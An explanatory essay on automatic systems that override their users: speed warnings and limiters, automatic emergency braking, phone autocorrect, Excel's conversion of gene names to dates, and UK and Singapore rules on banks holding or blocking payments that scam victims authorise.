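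Speeding, however, is far more common than drunk driving. British government surveys have found that more than 40% of cars exceed the limit on 30 mph roads when traffic flows freely. When speeding is that common, most warnings will be correct even if the system often misreads the limit. Drivers who resent correct warnings dislike interference with their choice of speed, so a more accurate camera would not satisfy them.

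American drivers seem fairly open to cars that discourage speeding. In a survey that IIHS published in 2024, more than 60% said they would accept a warning when they exceeded the speed limit, and about half would not mind a car that made the accelerator harder to press or restricted its speed. But they were judging a hypothetical car, and the 1974 seat belt interlock showed how much opinion can depend on daily use.

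California nevertheless rejected a milder mandate than the EU's. State senator Scott Wiener first proposed devices that would physically keep new cars from going more than 10 mph over the limit. The legislature weakened this to a single visual and audible warning at that threshold, starting with 2030 models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on the ground that a separate California rule would undermine the federal system of vehicle standards, not that drivers shouldn't have the warning.

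States have been more willing to impose real limiters on people with a record of speeding. Virginia and Washington passed such laws in 2025, and New York followed in 2026 with a law for certain repeat offenders, with a threshold of 16 violations. Fix (2026), in *The latest 'solution' to reckless driving could limit freedom*, objected that the threshold could later fall to 10 and asked why anyone that dangerous should still be allowed to drive. One answer, which also applies to breath interlocks, is that a limiter removes the dangerous part of driving and leaves the rest. But a misread speed limit matters more when the driver cannot easily override the limiter. A limiter that applied a side road's 25 mph limit on a highway would endanger the traffic behind.

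### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking acts in the last second or two before a crash, when there is no time to ask the driver. Radar, cameras or both track what is ahead, and software estimates how soon the car would hit it. The car normally warns the driver first, then brakes by itself if the driver does nothing or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Many systems let the driver cancel the braking by steering away or pressing hard on the accelerator.

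Automatic braking mostly corrects slips and lapses of attention, because almost no driver means to hit the car in front. That probably explains why it has met little of the hostility that greeted the seat-belt interlock, even though it takes over the brakes.

IIHS has found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking have about half as many police-reported front-to-rear crashes as the same models without them. A data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA put the reduction at 49%. The evidence that automatic braking protects pedestrians is weaker. Another IIHS study found that braking systems with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but made no difference in the dark on unlit roads.

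False activations, which drivers call phantom braking, are harder to measure. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after receiving 278 complaints, or about one for every 6,000 cars. The same month, it began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints, or about one for every 1,200 cars, but the Tesla complaints concerned sudden braking while driver-assistance features were in use. Some owners of other makes have sued. Many drivers never report a false activation, so complaints understate how often it happens and are an unreliable way to compare makes.

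If a car brakes automatically when it doesn't need to, it frightens the driver on an empty road, but in dense traffic the driver behind may not stop in time. The US standard for automatic braking therefore includes tests for false alarms, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking sharply.

False alarms are harder to prevent at higher speeds because the car must brake earlier to avoid a crash. At 30 mph on a dry road, a car that brakes hard, slowing by 8 meters per second each second, must start about 0.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. At 60 mph it must start about 1.7 seconds before. The driver may still be planning to change lanes at that point, so the car has to override the driver on weaker evidence that a crash is coming.

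NHTSA's 2024 standard requires automatic emergency braking systems to activate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians, and to avoid collisions in a range of tests, some in the dark. The deadline for major carmakers was September 2029. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving it to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA argued in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had not progressed as fast as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

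Almost all new cars already have automatic braking and would keep it during the delay, which would give carmakers more time to meet the harder tests. In 2024 NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. On that estimate, building cars to a lower standard for two years could lead to roughly 700 more deaths, unless carmakers improve their systems early or rushed systems would have caused crashes.

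Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the decision especially puzzling because the Department of Transportation is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, but many self-driving cars carry more expensive sensors than an ordinary family car. In May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill that would extend automatic braking protections to cyclists and motorcyclists, which Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed.

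## Autocorrect and automatic data conversion

A car's automatic brakes may not activate once in years of driving, but a phone keyboard can replace one or more words per minute of typing. It makes these changes without the user's approval, and most users tolerate them. Geneticists were less tolerant of Microsoft Excel, which for about twenty years converted some gene names into dates, with no way to turn the feature off.

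### How autocorrect chooses a word

*Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach et al., 2017), which describes Google's phone keyboard, puts the error rate for touchscreen typing at 8–9% of letters. If errors are independent, about a third of five-letter words would contain at least one wrong letter.

Autocorrect treats the typed letters as a message garbled by a noisy channel, in this case the user's thumbs, and works backwards to the likeliest original. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) gives the rule. For typed input x, the keyboard looks for the word w that maximises

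P(w) × P(x given w).

A language model supplies P(w), the probability that the user meant the word w before considering the taps. A spatial model supplies P(x given w), the probability of the tap locations x if the user meant w. The spatial model usually centres a bell curve on each key, so it treats accidentally hitting an adjacent key as more likely than hitting a distant one. By Bayes' rule, the product of these two probabilities is proportional to the probability that the user meant w, given the taps.

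The keyboard also scores the letters exactly as typed, and replaces them only if another word scores higher by a set margin. For example, if a sailor correctly types "cay", a small sandy island, the keyboard also scores "cat", because the T key is next to Y.

| Candidate | P(w) | P("cay" typed, given w) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cay | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.00000045 |
| cat | 1 in 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.0000015 |

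When someone types "cay", the keyboard scores "cat" 3.3 times as high. If it replaces a word whenever an alternative scores at least twice as high, it will change "cay" to "cat". If these are the only candidates, the change will be right 77% of the time, but wrong every time someone means "cay".

A margin of two treats a wrong correction as twice as bad as an uncorrected typo. Raising it to five would save "cay", but the keyboard would then never correct a "cat" mistyped as "cay". Google's keyboard requires more evidence before changing a valid word, because users find such changes especially annoying. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of "you're far" becoming "you're fat". The keyboard can also adapt to its owner's vocabulary. If this sailor writes "cay" ten times as often as other people, the word's score rises to three times that of "cat", and the keyboard leaves it alone.

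Older keyboards estimated P(w) by counting short sequences of words. Neural language models can use much more of the sentence, and after "we anchored off the" a good one would give "cay" a much higher probability than usual. Apple added a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to the iPhone's autocorrect in 2023, and Google's Gboard also uses neural networks to predict words. But a more confident language model can also do more damage when it is wrong. *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024) notes that a strong enough language signal can override a key the user hit accurately. Its remedy is to always enter the key the user tapped if the tap was near the key's centre.

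A keyboard can also use context to revise words that the user has already finished. For example, it can change "Food" to "Good" when the next word is "luck". In Google's test, in which people typed quickly and didn't correct their mistakes, revising earlier words cut the share of wrong words from 5.8% to 5.1%. Ouyang and colleagues warned that users might find these revisions surprising, and suggested limiting them to recent words and high-confidence corrections.

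### What it does for typists

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of phone typing, found that people who used autocorrect typed faster than those who used no aid, while those who picked suggested words from a list typed more slowly. In the study, 37,370 volunteers copied 15 English sentences on their own phones. The study also analysed a subsample of 1,475 Americans chosen to match the US population in age and gender.

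| Aid used | Words per minute, everyone | Words per minute, US subsample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Autocorrect only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Suggestions only | 32.8 | 35.4 |

In the US subsample, neither aid made a statistically significant difference. The study also cannot show that autocorrect made anyone faster, because Palin and colleagues inferred who used it from corrections in the typing log. A typist who had autocorrect switched on but made no typos would have counted as using no aid. Autocorrect users and unaided typists both left errors in just over 2% of characters.

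Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) measured what happens when autocorrect fails in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*. They built their own autocorrect, modelled on slightly dated Android keyboards, and analysed typing by 150 people who each copied 30 phrases. They had set the phrases, so they knew which word each person meant. Of 1,238 autocorrections, 93% were right. Many of the wrong ones changed names such as Dowd and Whitt, which are rare in general but were what the person meant to type.

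Fixing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average. Participants missed or did not bother to fix 36% of wrong corrections, leaving about 31 wrong words in 4,500 phrases. Alharbi and colleagues found that autocorrect had no significant effect on speed, but they compared phrases it had changed with phrases it had not, and many of the unchanged phrases contained nothing to correct. Matching the speed of error-free typing may therefore count as a success. Suggestions did slow people down. Words picked from the list took about two seconds longer than typed ones, partly because people had to stop and read the list.

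Complaints have continued despite the newer language models. In June 2026, criticism of the iPhone's built-in keyboard became a trending topic in China, according to 凤凰网's *iPhone史上最难用的功能，把网友惹怒了* (2026). Letem světem Applem's *Autokorekce na iPhonu zlobí* (2026), a Czech guide to taming autocorrect, warned that it can turn a correctly typed word into something else. Adorno (2026) listed Apple's "ever-learning keyboard" in *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27*. These anecdotes come from a very large user base and do not show that error rates have risen.

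Apple's keyboard also has a list of phrases it will not suggest, on subjects from bodily functions to Santa Claus, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone keyboard's hidden word list revealed by Swipeblocked* (2026). Apple has not published the list. The Jerusalem Post's *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms* reports that it includes "Dictator Trump" and "Sleepy Joe". Here the company is deciding what its keyboard should help people write rather than guessing what they meant. The intrusion is mild, because users need only a few extra taps when a suggestion is missing.

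### How Excel turned genes into dates

Some of the short symbols geneticists use for genes look like dates. When a user types or imports MARCH1, the symbol for the gene "Membrane Associated Ring-CH-Type Finger 1", Excel by default converts it to 1-Mar. SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep. Excel can also convert laboratory identifiers to numbers. For example, it treats the E in 2310009E13 as scientific notation and changes the code to 2.31E+19.

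Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) first reported in *Mistaken Identifiers* that Excel was converting gene names to dates, after they noticed strange entries in their own data. They found at least 30 vulnerable names and warned that the conversions were irreversible. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so the original text is lost once someone saves the file. The date does not always identify the gene, because MARCH1 and a different gene, MARC1, both become 1 March.

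Two surveys measured how often the errors appeared in published papers. Both covered only papers that came with gene lists in Excel files.

| Survey | Papers with Excel gene lists | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ziemann and colleagues, 18 journals, 2005–2015 | 3,597 | 704 (19.6%) |
| Abeysooriya and colleagues, open-access genomics papers, 2014–2020 | 11,117 | 3,436 (30.9%) |

In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) searched a much wider range of journals than the earlier survey and also caught dates that had turned into five-digit numbers, which the earlier survey had missed. The rise from a fifth to nearly a third therefore does not mean that scientists became more careless. The five-digit numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files examined. Without them the share would be roughly 26%, and the choice of journals probably explains much of the remaining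 gap. Within the later survey, the share stayed between 28% and 33% every year.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports 23,861 converted gene names, or about 34 per affected paper. A paper counted as affected even if only one name in thousands was wrong. In 166 of the 987 damaged files, a reader could not work out the missing names from other information in the file.

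### Why the genes changed before Excel did

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, had known about the problem for years. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee first tried to publicise the settings that prevent conversion, then accepted that it could never reach everyone who lists genes in Excel. Formatting a column as text before adding data protects the names, but Excel can still convert them to dates if any colleague later opens a plain-text copy of the list with the default settings.

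HGNC therefore renamed 27 genes during 2019, changing MARCH1 to MARCHF1 and SEPT1 to SEPTIN1, for example, despite mixed reactions from researchers who worked on them. It announced the changes in August 2020. Elspeth Bruford, its coordinator, told The Verge that Microsoft had "very little incentive" to alter a feature that so many other customers used.

Her explanation fits the incentives. Date conversion saves a huge number of office workers a little effort, while its errors do Microsoft almost no harm and fall on a small group that can't easily stop using Excel. The geneticists also had a single body that could rename a gene for everyone. But the two groups' interests conflicted less than this suggests, because Microsoft could have offered an off switch without taking the feature away from anyone. LibreOffice, a free rival, had stopped converting gene names by the time of the 2021 survey.

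In 2022, Microsoft began testing a switch to turn off automatic data conversion, but the first version could not turn off date conversion. Microsoft told customers in *Control data conversions in Excel* that "we aren't changing Excel defaults". The date option reached ordinary users of Excel for Windows and Mac in October 2023. That month, Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* also announced an optional warning before Excel converts data in a plain-text file. The switch does not work while a macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, is running.

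Excel still converts data unless the user opts out, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*. The new setting helps only people who know they need it. HGNC staff recalled in *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) that researchers with lists of tens of thousands of genes often "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring". Someone who knows enough to find the setting could probably have protected the column without it.

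Renaming genes has not fully solved the problem either. *Gene Updater* reports that 28 of 81 gene files published in June 2022 (35%) still contained dates, though the sample is small and old names remain in old data. Abeysooriya and colleagues also found 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 groups of organisms, most of them outside the committee's authority. Other languages add more vulnerable names. A Finnish copy of Excel can apparently turn the gene TAMM41 into January 1941, because the Finnish for January is *tammikuu*.

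Medical laboratories face a similar problem with long specimen numbers, which spreadsheets may round or put into scientific notation, according to *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology*. Excel keeps only 15 digits of a number, so ten specimens whose 16-digit numbers differ only in the last digit can end up with the same number.

### Why people forgive keyboards

Excel probably spoils a smaller share of entries than a phone keyboard does. In a list of 20,000 genes, 34 wrong names would be an error rate of 0.17%. But nearly every date that Excel creates in a column of gene names is wrong, because hardly anyone enters dates there, whereas the great majority of autocorrections are right. Autocorrect therefore often helps phone users despite its errors, while date conversion did not help geneticists.

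Wrong data conversions can also be harder to notice and undo than wrong autocorrections. A wrong autocorrection appears where the user is already looking, a moment after they typed the word, and they can restore the original with a tap or two. A value wrongly converted to a date may be 7,000 rows down in a file that someone pasted in all at once, and a geneticist who discovers the error a year later may no longer have the original value.

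Autocorrect is less visible than it seems, though. Alharbi's participants left more than a third of its errors in place. Those errors are tolerable because the stakes are usually low and the reader is human. A friend invited to "anchor off the cat" will probably work out what the sailor meant, but software that matches gene names between two files will find no match for a name that has been converted to 1-Mar.

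Makers can make automatic corrections easier to notice without removing them. Since 2023 the iPhone has briefly underlined the words it changes, and users can tap one to restore the original. Excel can also warn users about automatic conversions, but they have to turn the warning on first, so it does little for people who have never heard of the problem.

### Harms and lawsuits

Serious harm from an autocorrected word seems to be rare. In 2012 two schools in Georgia locked down after a phone changed "gunna" to "gunman" in a text message sent to the wrong number. In 2011 an English court dealt with a killing after a quarrel that press reports traced to a phone changing "mutter" to "nutter". In both cases the harm came only from how people reacted to the altered word, and a second mistake or an existing quarrel contributed. Embarrassment is a more common result. In 2006 a Californian lawyer's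 spellchecker replaced "sua sponte", meaning on the court's own initiative, with "sea sponge" throughout a brief.

The gene errors have wasted a lot of work but caused little known injury. Techdirt's *Scientists Forced To Change Names Of Human Genes* reported in 2020 that they did not seem to have led to any serious errors. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that they rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but consider them a symptom of wider overreliance on spreadsheets. In a better-known spreadsheet failure, England's public health agency temporarily lost about 15,000 positive COVID-19 tests in 2020 because an old file format ran out of rows, not because of automatic conversion.

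Court decisions that depend on an autocorrected word also appear to be very rare, and the manslaughter case concerned the killing, not the phone maker's liability. One likely reason is that most losses are too small to sue over. Causation is also hard to prove, because a sent message does not normally show whether the phone or its owner chose the word. A maker could also argue that the user could have read the message before sending it or switched autocorrect off. If a typing error costs money, as in a mistaken online order, contract rules on input errors may let the customer undo the deal without showing that the keyboard was at fault.

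## Bank holds on payments the customer has authorised

A single bad bank transfer can cost a customer their life savings. English law requires banks to carry out a customer's clear payment instruction promptly, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. But since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, known as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Banks therefore have a strong financial reason to question instructions they are generally required to carry out.

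### The duty to obey

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In February 2018 a man phoned Dr Robin Philipp, claiming to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, and to be investigating fraud at the firm that held much of Dr Philipp's savings. The caller convinced Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". Dr Philipp transferred £950,000 to his wife's account at Barclays. In March the couple visited a Barclays branch twice, and Mrs Philipp ordered payments of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates.

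Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of two payments to ask whether she had requested it and wished to proceed, and both times she said yes. The payments totalled £700,000, most of the couple's life savings. A police officer had already visited to warn them, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate. When the police alerted Barclays directly, it froze the account. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000, and the couple falsely told the bank's fraud department that they would lose a contract if the money did not go that day.

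Mrs Philipp argued that the size and destination of the payments should have made Barclays suspicious, and that it then had a duty not to pay. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. If the account holds enough money and the instruction is clear, the bank's duty to pay is strict, and "the wisdom or risks" of the payment are not its concern. Its duty to take reasonable care applies only where there is doubt about what the customer wants or whether the instruction is really the customer's. Refusing a clear instruction normally breaches the bank's contract with the customer.

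Mrs Philipp's lawyers also argued that she had not "really intended" to pay criminals. The Court answered that an intention is no less real because it rests on a false belief. In Norman's terms for errors, she had not made a slip, because she sent the sums she meant to send to the accounts she meant to pay. The two telephone calls would have caught a mistyped amount or an impostor at the counter, but they did not protect her because Barclays asked only whether she wanted to make the payment, and she said truthfully that she did.

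Barclays could lawfully block the third payment because its standard terms let it refuse any payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud. The Court pointed out that a right to refuse is not the same as a duty to refuse. If the terms had not included this right, Mrs Philipp could potentially have sued the bank for any loss its refusal caused.

### Why a dishonest agent is different

An earlier case, *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, had seemed to support Mrs Philipp. It established the Quincecare duty, which requires a bank to make inquiries before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone giving instructions on a customer's behalf, such as a company director, is defrauding that customer. In 2022 the Court of Appeal reasoned that a bank should protect a deceived customer in the same way.

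The Supreme Court held that the Quincecare duty concerns whether the person instructing the bank has the customer's authority. A director authorised to sign a company's cheques has no authority to use them to steal from it. The Court cited litigation from the 1920s and 1930s over Lord Terrington, who held a power to draw cheques on another man's account "without restriction" and used the money to pay his own debts and buy a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that nobody could reasonably read those words as allowing this. A bank that has good reason to suspect such an agent must check with the customer. If it pays without checking and the agent had no authority, it cannot take the money from the customer's account.

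The same reasoning protects joint account holders from each other, and customers whom the bank has reason to think lack mental capacity. It did not protect Mrs Philipp because she gave the instructions herself, so there was no one else's authority for Barclays to check.

In Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023), the barristers who represented her called it odd that companies should get more protection than individuals. The Court had anticipated this complaint, saying that the rule covers anyone, company or not, who lets another person operate an account. That is logically correct, but individuals mostly run their own accounts, so in practice companies benefit more.

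The barristers' other criticism is stronger. The Court accepted that a bank might be right to pause a payment if it knew something important that the customer did not, such as a tip-off from the police. It took the idea from an Australian judgment, which gave the example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a particular loading platform and should not follow the order literally on finding the platform about to burn. The Court left open whether this was the right test, but said it could not have helped Mrs Philipp because she knew the amounts, payees and country as well as Barclays did. Guildhall Chambers replied that customers may know such facts without understanding their significance, whereas a bank can "join the dots".

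A bank's main advantage over its customer is that it has seen thousands of similar payments and knows how many were fraudulent. The Court's test gives this knowledge no weight. But sharing it with Mrs Philipp might not have saved her, since she carried on after the police had told her much the same thing.

The Court did allow one claim to continue. Mrs Philipp told Barclays about the fraud on 27 March 2018, but the bank did not try to recall the money until 31 May. The judges thought faster action would probably have recovered nothing, but they could not rule out a recovery without a trial.

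### Refunds without a duty to refuse

The Supreme Court said that Parliament and regulators, not judges, should decide who bears the losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Parliament had passed a law on the subject two weeks earlier. Until then, victims depended mainly on a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% for most other firms.

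The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the mandatory rules, which took effect on 7 October 2024 and cover bank transfers within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and charities. The sending bank must normally refund the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank then pays the sending bank half of the refund, which gives it a reason it previously lacked to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The rules exclude transfers to the customer's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. They also exclude international payments, so they would not have helped Mrs Philipp.

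Customers must also meet a standard of caution. They should heed specific warnings from their bank, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable questions about the claim, and agree to involve the police. A bank can refuse a refund only if it proves the customer failed to do one of these things through gross negligence, meaning a significant degree of carelessness. It cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

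Banks cannot easily avoid reimbursing scam victims by warning them first. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement* (2023), a warning counts against the customer only if the bank tailored it to that person, that payment and that type of scam. Even a customer who goes ahead after such a warning is not automatically grossly negligent, and the bank must consider whether it should have stopped the payment. In the first 18 months of the scheme, banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

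None of this changed the duty in *Philipp*. A bank that carries out a scam victim's clear instruction has still done what its contract requires, even though it has to pay for the resulting loss.

### What happens to a suspicious payment

Suppose a customer orders a £5,000 transfer to a new payee on a Monday morning. Before the money leaves, the bank's software estimates the risk of fraud from details such as the amount, the payee and the customer's usual behaviour. The bank also checks whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. The name check catches some mistyped account numbers, but a fraudster can defeat it by giving the victim the account's real name.

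If the risk seems high, the bank shows a warning or asks a question. Santander, for example, asked customers paying sellers on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person. If they said no, it blocked the payment and suggested a safer way to pay.

If the answers do not settle the matter, the bank may hold the payment. UK banks already had until the end of the next business day, here Tuesday, to deliver a transfer, although most arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day, here Friday, if by the end of Tuesday they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that this suspicion must be based on objective facts, not speculation,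 and that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious.

The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Tuesday that it has delayed the payment, why, and what information it needs. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the receiving bank. Specialist teams talk to the customer and try to get them to reconsider, which people in the industry call "breaking the spell". Meanwhile the £5,000 stays in the account and earns any interest due, but the customer cannot spend it.

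The bank must release the money as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. It may not routinely hold payments for the maximum time allowed. If it still suspects fraud, it can refuse the payment where its contract or the law allows. The FCA also lets the bank try to dissuade the customer from sending the money some other way, because a determined customer may go to another bank.

### Why banks hold more payments than customers would choose

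If the £5,000 payment is a scam that the rules cover, the sending bank refunds £4,900 after the excess and gets half of that back from the receiving bank, so it loses £2,450. If the payment is genuine, the hold costs the bank very little. For holds under the new power, it owes the customer only the interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a credit card late fee. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a needless hold costs £50 in total, £45 of it to the customer. The threshold formula then gives a different answer depending on whose losses it includes.

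| Whose losses count | Loss if a scam goes through | Cost of a needless hold | Hold if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | £5,000 | £50 | 1% |
| Sending bank that must refund | £2,450 | £5 | 0.2% |
| Sending bank that need not refund | £0 | £5 | Never worthwhile |
| Customer who would get a refund | £100 | £45 | 31% |
| Customer who would not | £5,000 | £45 | 0.9% |

The refund rule lowers the bank's threshold but raises the customer's, because a customer who is sure of a refund has little financial reason to want a hold. The customer's true threshold is below 31%, because victims also suffer distress that a refund does not remove. If avoiding that distress were worth £1,000 to the customer, the threshold would be about 4%, still 20 times the bank's.

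This gap matters because fraud is rare. Victims report roughly 35,000 scam payments a month on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, which handles about five billion payments a year, so about one payment in 12,000 is a reported scam. At that rate, the detector described earlier, which catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments, would flag about 133 genuine payments for every scam it caught. If each payment were for £5,000, holding those genuine payments would cost £6,650 to prevent a £5,000 loss. The bank would bear only £665 of that cost and would save £2,450, so it would hold them.

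Banks probably do not go quite that far, because their software is better than this at ranking payments by risk, and customers whose payments are wrongly held complain or leave. The law also requires reasonable grounds for suspicion before a bank holds a payment for several days, and a one-in-500 chance of fraud would be hard to describe that way. But a bank can show another warning, ask more questions or pause a payment for a few hours without meeting that test.

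### What the refund rule has achieved

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (July 2026) to review its policy. The evaluation compares scams from April to December 2023 with those in the first year of mandatory refunds. It draws on 25 interviews and data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments.

The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator reports 88%, mainly because Frontier Economics included scams that the rules do not cover. Refund rates still ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, although differences in how firms record claims explain part of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others rejected none for that reason.

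The new rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Other measures arrived at about the same time, including the power to delay payments and a wider rollout of name checks. Frontier Economics therefore concluded only that the refund rule was a key driver of the fall. Its best evidence is that losses fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. Those firms had the most to gain from improving, but their losses might have fallen anyway, because unusually high figures tend to be followed by lower ones.

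The interviews strengthen the case. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds prompted a review led by its chief executive. It then introduced new detection models and a way to hold and release risky payments.

The Frontier Economics data also include only scams that victims reported within six months. These had made up about 80% of the total value before the policy, but victims of investment fraud can take well over a year to realise they have been defrauded.

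Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. However, losses to international scams, which the refund rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year. If this rise came from fraudsters displaced by the policy, and if slow frauds fell as much as the others, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy's benefits probably exceeded its costs, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but the study could not measure it. In its response, the Payment Systems Regulator mentioned only the higher range and attributed the whole £73 million to the policy.

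Neither range includes the inconvenience to customers whose genuine payments were delayed. Firms did not provide comparable figures on how many payments they held or how often they were wrong, so Frontier Economics had to rely mostly on interviews and surveys. One firm admitted it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and others worried about holding up companies' payrolls. But the ombudsman for complaints against banks reported relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful for the intervention.

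The missing cost of needless holds could be large enough to matter. At £50 each, 340,000 extra needless holds a year would cancel out a £17 million benefit. That is about ten for each of the 34,800 scams the study estimates are prevented each year, and a detector can easily make ten false alarms for every scam it catches. But many interventions cost customers far less than £50, and banks stopped some scams by closing fraudsters' accounts rather than holding payments. Without figures on false alarms, nobody can say whether the policy's benefits exceed its full costs.

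### Customers who insist

In a survey published on Finextra by Tunic Pay, a company that offers banks an alternative to routine warnings, two in three people said they took no notice of the warnings they clicked through. Direct contact seems to work better. A survey by the Australian bank NAB (2024) found that about four in ten Australians had heard from their bank about a possible scam in the past year, and three in four of those said they took action to prevent a loss. Both companies have an interest in these results, and a person who says they acted on a warning may never have been in danger. A research paper for the Payment Systems Regulator suggested that banks could make warnings more effective by removing them from low-risk payments, so that customers do not get used to dismissing them.

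Customers can easily get past a soft stop such as Santander's question about Facebook Marketplace purchases. According to BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, the bank blocked 1,899 payments between December 2023 and mid-May 2024 because the customer had not seen the item. In another 7,950 cases, about four in five of the total, the customer changed their answer after the block and the payment went through.

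Only 240 of those 7,950 payments, or 3%, were found to be scams. A block that customers could not override would have stopped about 32 payments not known to be scams for every known scam. By the threshold formula, that would be worthwhile only if the average scam cost at least 32 times as much as a needless block, for example £320 against £10. Most of the customers who insisted on paying got what they paid for, though some may have lied to get the payment through.

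Victims of long-running scams are harder to help, because they trust the fraudster more than the bank. In a case decided by the Channel Islands' financial ombudsman in June 2026, a woman had told HSBC in Jersey that her father was the victim of a romance scam and refused to believe it. A few days later the bank's software flagged a £350 payment, and the bank asked him to confirm it. When he did not reply, the bank cancelled the payment, but it let through later ones with the same reference. He sent more than £23,000 between his daughter's call and April 2025, when staff intervened. HSBC then blocked his accounts and arranged a meeting with the police, but he still did not believe it was a scam.

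HSBC argued that it had a strict duty to pay. CIFO's *Ombudsman Final Decision* ordered a refund with interest. It rejected HSBC's argument partly because the bank had cancelled the £350 payment, which showed that it could refuse. That inference would fail in English law, because the Supreme Court held that a right to refuse a payment does not imply a duty to refuse it. But the ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, which is a broader question. The daughter's warning also makes this a stronger case than Mrs Philipp's first two payments, because HSBC had heard from someone who knew the victim and could identify the suspicious payments.

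### Singapore lets the police overrule the victim

Singapore has gone further by allowing payments to be blocked even when scam victims insist on making them. In 86% of the scams reported there in the first half of 2024, victims mostly sent or withdrew the money themselves, according to The Star's *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts* (2025). Since 1 July 2025, under the power described in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow money for one.

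A restriction order blocks transfers, cash machines and credit, but the person can still get money for bills and daily essentials. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reported that the police may use it only as a last resort, and that it lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, for a total of about six months. The order stays in force during an appeal. Appeals go to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025* explains. This is a weak safeguard for such a strong power, because the police review their own orders. Some members of parliament called the measure intrusive, according to MyJoyOnline.

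Singapore's police have rarely used restriction orders so far. They had issued 12 by 15 February 2026 and lifted one, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). By comparison, in January and February 2026 the police and five banks sent text alerts to more than 2,100 suspected victims. The Singapore Police Force (2026) estimates that the alerts prevented about S$24 million in losses. That figure depends on guessing what people would have sent, but it suggests that many victims listen to a specific warning.

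The orders are for people like a 75-year-old woman who lost about S$600,000 over three or four years to a man posing as Elon Musk. She believed she was helping to save his business and stopped only when the police issued an order (Mothership, 2026).

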